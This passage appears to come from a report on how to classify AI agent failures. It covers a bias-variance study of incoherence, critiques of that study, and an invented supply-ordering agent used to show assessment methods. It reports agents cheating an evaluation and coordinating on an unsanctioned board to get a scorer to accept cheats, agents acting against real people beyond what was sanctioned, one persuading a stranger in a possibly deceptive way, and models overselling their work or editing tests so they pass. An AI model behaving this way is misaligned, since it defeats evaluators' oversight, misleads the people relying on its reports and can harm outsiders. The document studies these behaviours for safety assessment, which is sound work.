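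Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a model if it performs some task well, whether or not the network represents that goal, so describing these agents as pursuing goals doesn't explain how they choose. Shah and colleagues also caution that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so we can learn little from them about how often it happens.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

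Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure dominates in language models. They gave each model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much individual results scatter around that average. The study's main measure, incoherence, is variance divided by total error. An incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 means its mistakes cancel out on average. The revised paper calls this "error-incoherence", a better name because the measure concerns only errors.

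Suppose a programming task has 25 automated tests. Over many attempts, an agent's code always passes 9 of them and passes each of the other 16 in 75% of attempts. The study scores a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, so perfect code would score 1 on every test.

- On each unreliable test, the average score falls short by 0.25. Squaring this gives 0.0625, and averaging over all 25 tests gives a squared bias of 16/25 × 0.0625 = 0.04.
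- The variance on each unreliable test is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, which averages to 16/25 × 0.1875 = 0.12.
- The total error is 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.16, so the incoherence is 0.12 / 0.16 = 0.75.

Three quarters of this agent's error therefore comes from inconsistency. If the task allows it, averaging four independent answers would cut the variance from 0.12 to 0.03 and leave the bias unchanged, reducing the incoherence from 0.75 to 0.43. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the pattern with OpenAI's o4-mini, averaging up to 32 answers to each question. An agent acting in the world usually can't average its attempts, because it can't undo an action and try again.

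### What the study found

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its objectives. They usually collected at least 30 answers per question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a probability-based version of the formula, and two alternatives gave similar results.

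**Reasoning length.** Incoherence increased with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions, across all the tasks and leading models the researchers measured. Questions that take more reasoning are also harder, so they also compared the longer half of the attempts at each question with the shorter half. The longer attempts were about as accurate but substantially more incoherent. Setting a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

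Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion weights, made fewer errors overall. Their errors were more consistent on easy MMLU questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. On GPQA, incoherence at a given reasoning length was almost the same for every model size.

The researchers also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seem to have learned where to go sooner than how to keep going there reliably. The researchers also cite an older survey in which one group of people ranked animals, AI models, famous people and institutions by intelligence and another ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent,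 but only 15 people took part, and the survey measured impressions rather than behaviour.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for badly specified training objectives. They believe their own tasks had no serious flaws of this kind, but worry that where such flaws exist, bias could become the main source of error as models improve. On that view, reward hacking deserves more attention.

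### Criticisms of the measure

In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the forum writer RobertM objects that the incoherent share of a model's error does not show how large the error is. A model with tiny errors could be almost entirely incoherent, and a broken model that always gives the same answer would be perfectly coherent. He adds that the study largely assumes that models don't deceive their testers. A model that behaved well in tests and badly elsewhere would show no bias in the tests.

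Another weakness of the measure used for programming is that a result of 0 can mean either that the agent pursued a wrong goal every time or that it failed in a different way every time. If a test passes with probability p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p), so its incoherence is p. A test that the agent fails in every attempt therefore has an incoherence of 0, even if 30 attempts contain 30 unrelated bugs.

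High variance doesn't rule out a goal, either. An agent whose goal is always to make the tests pass might edit a test in one attempt and write the expected answers into the program in the next. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, which discusses the earlier theory behind the study, similarly points out that an agent can look less coherent because it is more goal-directed and less bound to fixed responses.

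*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't establish the conclusion, focusing on how they group questions by reasoning length. The experiments also compare attempts at the same question, which partly answers this criticism. But an attempt may be long because the model has already become confused, in which case shortening the reasoning wouldn't help. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the basic finding but argues that "incoherence" covers at least three kinds of failure, each with its own cause and remedy.

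There is also evidence of consistent misbehaviour on hard tasks. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work, and predicts that such problems will be more common and more visible on tasks that are difficult or hard to check. Exaggerating in the same direction every time is bias, but automatic tests wouldn't record it because they don't check what the model claims about its work.

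The study is still good evidence that an assessor shouldn't expect one attempt at a long task to predict the next, but it is much weaker evidence about which failures will do the most harm. It also tested only models from 2025.

### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a multi-day hack that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used the board. Within four hours, agents found a general way to cheat on the evaluation, then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept cheats.

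Later that month, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in one of its own cybersecurity evaluations had acted against real people and organisations. Ten of the 122 runs contained a total of 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's technical paper, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, says the attempts failed and caused no known harm. According to Scientific American, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they didn't break out of their test environment. In the most serious case, an agent tried persistently, and possibly deceptively, to persuade a stranger to accept its code, but he refused.

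Both incidents are evidence that current agents can competently pursue an unauthorised aim. Breakdown or random error wouldn't keep hundreds of agents working on the same problem for days, or keep one agent working on a stranger. AISI's agents acted competently even though they failed, because their actions served a recognisable purpose.

AISI's figures also show that variance's share of the error is a poor measure of danger. If a run scores 1 when it contains an unsanctioned action and 0 (the correct result) when it doesn't, the average is 10/122, or 0.082. The squared bias is then 0.007 and the variance is 0.075, which makes the misbehaviour 92% incoherent. (This pools seven models, so some of the variance reflects differences between them.) Yet within the worst run, an agent pursued one aim persistently. Variation between runs makes misbehaviour harder to predict but doesn't make any single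 run less purposeful.

### Why the incidents don't reveal the mechanism

An agent could have kept up such an effort by planning, by following a general routine that reward had strengthened, such as "find out how this is scored", or by imitating what people in its training text write about breaking into systems. All three would produce skilled, persistent behaviour, so investigators would need to run revaluation tests or examine the networks' internals to tell them apart.

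The agents' aims are uncertain too. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot. A commenter on the post offers a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found that hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped. In AISI's case, it isn't clear how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. If it believed they were part of the exercise, its mistake was partly a misunderstanding of the situation, and better information might have prevented it. The agents also didn't all behave alike. A passage quoted in a forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* describes one that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

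We also don't know how unfamiliar these situations were to the agents. If training had rewarded similar behaviour, the agents would have been repeating a practised skill, and the incidents would be weak evidence of how agents fail out of distribution. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to determine whether particular training runs reinforced this kind of misbehaviour and whether it appeared suddenly. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. An assessor should look for the results of any investigation before citing either incident as evidence about planners.

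Published incidents are also a biased sample. News outlets report on an agent that breaks into a company, but not on one that repeats a failing command until its time runs out. We therefore can't use published incidents to estimate what share of failures are competent.

### Evidence that should change the forecast

An assessor can make a better forecast from the agent's skills, aims and predictions than from its label.

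| Finding | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|
| Harmless changes, such as renamed tools or a new file layout, ruin the agent's work | Incompetent failure becomes more likely |
| Training tasks varied widely, but some simpler aim always earned the same reward as the intended one | Competent failure becomes more likely wherever the two aims separate |
| Training included tasks that separate the two aims | Competent pursuit of that particular wrong aim becomes less likely |
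| The agent's choices depend on its predictions, which stay accurate in the new setting | Incompetent failure becomes less likely, but any flaw in how it scores outcomes becomes more dangerous |
| The agent's choices depend on its predictions, which are often wrong in the new setting | Incompetent failure becomes more likely, however carefully the agent plans |

The assessor can test skill and aim separately, as in the CoinRun experiments, which changed the contrast in one test and moved the coin in another. Suppose the tests in a coding agent's training tasks always agreed with the written specification. The assessor can test the agent's skill by giving it an ordinary bug in a project with an unfamiliar build system, and its aim by giving it a familiar kind of project in which one test contradicts the specification. An agent that rewrites a correct program to satisfy the faulty test has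 kept its skill but pursued the wrong aim.

Before calling this a competent failure, the assessor should check that the agent could have done what was intended. Shah and colleagues require this ability in their definition, and count a model as having it if a little tuning, such as a better prompt, brings it out. The assessor can add a sentence to the prompt saying that the specification takes priority over the tests. If the agent then leaves the program alone and reports the faulty test, it already had the ability. If it still can't identify the contradiction, it failed at least partly because it lacked the skill.

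### Severity and detection

Competent failure is usually more dangerous than incompetent failure. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent pursuing a wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad results, whereas an incompetent one can only cause accidents. In the sphere game, an agent that did nothing would usually have scored 0 or 1, while the one that skilfully followed the wrong partner kept losing points. But this depends on what the agent can affect. An accident with the only copy of a database may do more harm than a skilful attempt to make a test pass.

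Counting failures is a poor way to estimate risk, because competent failures can be rare and costly. Suppose an agent fails in 500 of 10,000 tasks. In 495 of them it breaks down, at a cost of $100 each, and in 5 it competently does the wrong thing, at a cost of $20,000 each. Breakdowns make up 99% of the failures but only about a third of the loss ($49,500 out of $149,500).

The two kinds of failure also need different checks. Incompetent failure often shows up as an error message, an unfinished task or disagreement between repeated attempts, so running the same task several times is a good way to find it. Repetition is less useful against competent failure, because an agent with a consistent wrong aim may produce the same plausible result every time. The assessor needs a check that doesn't depend on the thing the agent may be pursuing. For the coding agent, someone could compare the finished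 program with the specification without looking at whether the tests passed. An agent that can predict the checks may also be able to hide the failure from them, so some checks should be ones it can't know about.

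## Classifying one agent in three configurations

After examining an agent's training, software, behaviour and internals, an assessor must combine the findings into one classification. Suppose a clinic uses an agent to order its supplies. The agent reads price lists and delivery terms, e-mails suppliers and places orders. Its instructions are to keep the clinic stocked at the lowest total cost. The example and its numbers are invented, but researchers run similar tests. *EconEvals* (2025) has language-model agents buy equipment within a budget, and *Vending-Bench* (2025) has them e-mail wholesalers whose replies a language model writes.

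The developer offers three configurations:

- **A** is a language model fine-tuned on 20,000 orders by human buyers. It writes one command at a time, without reasoning first.
- **B** is the same model after outcome-based reinforcement learning, and it reasons at length. In training, it earned a reward for ordering the right goods at the lowest total cost. A language model wrote the suppliers' e-mails.
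- **C** is B inside a scaffold. The scaffold copies the price lists and delivery terms into B's prompt, drafts three possible orders, has a language model predict the result of each, and scores the predictions. It recommends the best-scoring order to B, which then places whatever order it chooses.

A supplier called Harlow was the cheapest in 90% of the human orders and 90% of the training tasks.

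### Changing the cheapest supplier

The revaluation test checks whether each configuration stops buying from Harlow once a rival, Brandt, becomes cheaper. In one trial, the clinic needs 100 boxes of gloves, which cost $4.00 each from Harlow and $4.20 each from Brandt. Delivery used to be free, but Harlow's delivery terms now include a $50 charge, so its total is $450 against Brandt's $420. In the control condition, the new charge is $10, and Harlow is still cheaper at $410. An agent that avoids any supplier with a new charge would switch in both conditions.

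The prices and the delivery terms are in separate files, and the instructions don't mention the change. Unannounced changes are hard even for strong models. *CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) changed the prices of an agent's tools while it was planning a trip. GPT-5 found the cheapest sequence of steps in nearly all of the shorter tasks when prices stayed the same, but its success rate fell by about 20 percentage points after a price change. Price changes reduced success more than banning a tool did, even though bans altered the best sequence more. The benchmark announced the bans, but the agent had to notice the price changes itself.

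The assessor runs 40 trials per condition, each with a different order. With so few trials, the usual formula for a confidence interval can give impossible results. For 38 successes out of 40, it gives 88% to 102%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. For a proportion p in n trials, the 95% Wilson interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

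| Invented results | Switches when Brandt becomes cheaper | Switches when Harlow stays cheaper (control) | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 40 (18–45%) | 9 of 40 (12–38%) | 7.5 (−12 to 26) |
| B | 29 of 40 (57–84%) | 5 of 40 (5–26%) | 60 (39 to 73) |
| C | 38 of 40 (83–99%) | 2 of 40 (1–17%) | 90 (74 to 95) |

B and C clearly respond to the change in the cheapest supplier, not just to a charge appearing. A's results are compatible with no response at all.

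A can still compare costs, but it usually orders without reading the delivery terms, which it opened in only 13 of its 40 test trials. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) changed something that agents relied on in command-line tasks, such as whether a folder was writable, and then repeated the changed tasks with the change stated in the instructions. Stating the change recovered 72% of the lost performance on average. When the assessor similarly states the charge in A's instructions, A switches in 31 of 40 trials if the charge is $50 and in 10 of 40 if it is $10.

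Reinforcement learning can't be credited with all 17 of B's extra switches over A, because B also reasons before it acts. With its reasoning turned off, B switches in 16 trials. A switches in 20 if the prompt tells it to reason first. When both models reason, B switches in 9 more trials than A, a difference of 22.5 points with an interval from 1 to 41. The contribution of reinforcement learning could therefore be large or close to nothing, and the assessor would need more trials to find out which. C's switch rate is also 22.5 points higher than B's (6 to 38), but this difference alone doesn't show which part of the scaffold helped.

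### B passes, but its software contains no search

B may compare outcomes in its written reasoning, or it may have learned a rule such as "change supplier if the delivery charge is large". Its choices alone may not show which. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) showed by simulation that model-free strategies can look model-based in some versions of the two-step task. Orderly reasoning doesn't prove that an agent is planning either. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) removed the plan from coding agents' instructions, and one model still usually followed the standard steps of finding, reproducing, fixing and checking a bug.

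One remedy is to change the task so that the suspected rule gives the wrong answer. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a two-step task that occasionally reverses which choice usually leads where, so fixed rules based on where the last reward appeared stop working. The assessor similarly gives Brandt a delivery charge too, of $80. Harlow's $50 charge is still large, but Harlow is now the cheaper supplier, and B stays with it in 36 of 40 trials.

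The assessor then interrupts B after it has written down both totals, changes Brandt's from $420 to $470, and lets it continue. B orders from Harlow in 35 of 40 trials, compared with 9 of 40 when the assessor changes only the order's reference number. B's choice depends on the cost it predicts for each order, so B is model-based under the decision-time definition, at least for costs.

Delivery times give a different result. Suppose Brandt is cheaper but takes three weeks to deliver, and the clinic will run out of gloves in one. B correctly predicts the shortage in 38 of 40 trials when asked directly, but still chooses Brandt in 26 of 40 when placing the order. The training reward depended on goods and cost but not on delivery dates, and B mostly leaves delivery dates out of its comparisons too.

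### C's scaffold plans, but the model ignores the plan

C's scaffold compares three predicted outcomes before every order, so someone who read only the code would classify C as a planner. To test whether the comparison affects C's orders, the assessor swaps the scores so that the scaffold recommends Harlow when Brandt is cheaper. C still orders from Brandt in 36 of 40 trials. A real agent could plausibly behave this way. In experiments with an optional simulator, Qian and colleagues found that agents often discounted its results and became more confident in their initial, mistaken beliefs.

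A plan can influence an agent that doesn't follow it. Of the four models in *From Plan to Action*, DeepSeek-R1 complied least with the standard plan, yet its success dropped substantially when the plan was removed. So the assessor also removes the recommendation and leaves everything else in place. C switches in 37 of 40 trials, almost as many as before. When the assessor instead removes the copied price lists and delivery terms, C switches in 30, close to B's 29. C's advantage over B seems to come from having the delivery terms in its prompt, not from search.

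C should therefore be classified the same way as B. The scaffold's search doesn't determine what the system does. If the developer let the scaffold place the orders itself, C would become a planner in a stronger sense without any change to the model's weights.

### A probe finds a plan, but editing it changes nothing

The assessor trains a probe on B's internal activity just before B starts reasoning. On new orders, split evenly between the two suppliers, the probe correctly predicts B's choice 80% of the time. But editing the activity to push it towards the other supplier changes B's choice in 1 of 40 trials, no more often than a random edit does.

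Before concluding that B doesn't use this information, the assessor has to check that the edit had an effect. It changed which supplier B *mentioned* first in 28 of 40 trials. The probe had apparently detected the name B was about to write, which is usually but not always the supplier B chooses. The probe's output matched the first-mentioned supplier in 31 of 40 trials where the two differed.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) found this pattern in a real model in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. Just before the model named a wrong candidate in a reasoning puzzle, a probe could identify that candidate 97% of the time, but a similar probe identified the model's final answer only 22% of the time, close to chance. Replacing the model's internal activity changed the next candidate it named in 70% of cases and almost never changed the final answer. But in a different model answering multiple-choice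 questions, the final answer was easier to decode than the next option mentioned. An assessor therefore has to test both possibilities for each agent.

If the edit had changed neither the mention nor the order, the result would have been inconclusive. Han and colleagues also tried a gentler editing method at a point where it should have changed the answer directly. It changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion from their other results with that method. The location of an edit also matters. In the rhyming experiments of *Where's the Plan?*, edits at the last word of the first line redirected the rhyme in two large models, while edits at the line break after it had no effect.

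The assessor records that the probe found the next mention and that nobody has found an internal plan. There is still evidence that B plans in its written reasoning, because editing the written totals changed its orders.

### The completed record

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) publicly records each agent's base model, reasoning method, tools and safety practices, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used agents. The form below is narrower and records the evidence about how an agent chooses its actions.

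| Line (all entries invented) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object classified | Network writing one command at a time | Network with its written reasoning | Whole system, including the scaffold |
| Definition used | Decision-time | Decision-time | Decision-time |
| Source of competence | Human text and 20,000 human orders | As A, plus rewarded practice | As B, plus delivery terms in the prompt |
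| Contribution of reinforcement learning | None | 1 to 41 points on the revaluation test | As B |
| Simulator in training | No | Yes, for suppliers' e-mails | As B |
| Search at run time | None found | None in the code, but compares costs in writing | Code compares orders, but B ignores the result |
| Revaluation result (test / control) | 12 / 9 | 29 / 5 | 38 / 2 |
| Internal evidence | Not examined | Probe finds the next mention, not a plan | As B |
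| Risk arguments that apply | Copying of human buyers' bad habits | Exploiting gaps in the cost check; planner arguments where the harm would lower costs | As B |
| Expected failure | Orders from the usual supplier without checking | Competently finds a cheap order that arrives too late | As B |

Under the decision-time definition, B and C are model-based for costs, and there is no good evidence that A is. The assessor should attach the trials behind each entry, so that someone who prefers another definition can reclassify the agent without repeating the trials.

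### Which lines to redo after an update

| Update | Lines to redo | Lines that stand |
|---|---|---|
| New reinforcement learning run | All the others | Object classified, definition used |
| New scorer in C's scaffold | Search at run time, revaluation result, risk arguments, expected failure | The other six |
| Longer memory | Object classified, source of competence, search at run time, revaluation result, risk arguments, expected failure | Definition, reinforcement learning, simulator; internal evidence only for prompts without stored notes |

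A new training run changes the weights, so the old probe and revaluation results may no longer describe the model. Both tests need repeating even if the model does better on ordinary tasks. When Singh and colleagues trained a small model by reinforcement learning, its success rate rose from 36% to 57% on ordinary tasks but only from 7% to 11% on changed tasks. Replacing half of the training tasks with changed versions raised success on changed tasks to 28% and barely affected success on ordinary ones. The assessor should therefore check how often the cheapest supplier varied in the new run.

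A new scorer affects only C, but B might start following its recommendations, so the assessor has to repeat the swap. If B does follow them, the agent will act on the scorer's mistakes. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under broad conditions, selecting harder on an imperfect score can improve the true result up to a point and then make it worse. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) reports that, in games with several players, a language model's predicted gain grew as it compared more candidate actions, but its real gain didn't. Drafting 30 orders instead of three is therefore a reason to redo the same lines, even if the scoring prompt stays the same.

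If the agent has a longer memory, the assessor is classifying the agent together with its notes. A note that says "Harlow is cheapest" could stop B from opening the delivery terms, which would make it behave more like A. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) found that agents with past experience in their prompts increasingly submitted answers without first querying the database. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents were better at noticing that a new factor mattered than that a familiar factor's effect had reversed.

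The assessor should let the agent build up its notes while Harlow is cheapest before changing the charge. One retest may not be enough, so the assessor should repeat the test as the notes grow. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes one agent whose safety stayed stable as it accumulated experience, then collapsed at round 60.
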